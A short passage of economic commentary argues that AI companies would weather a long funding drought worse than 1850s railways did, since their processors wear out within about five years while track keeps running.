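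AI could cope less well than the railways with a long period without new funding. A railway company that couldn't raise money in 1850 could still run trains on the track it had. If AI companies couldn't buy processors for five years, most of the ones they own would be near the end of their useful lives. Hyperscalers could pay for some replacements with profits from their other businesses, unless the crash had left those profits committed to repaying debt.
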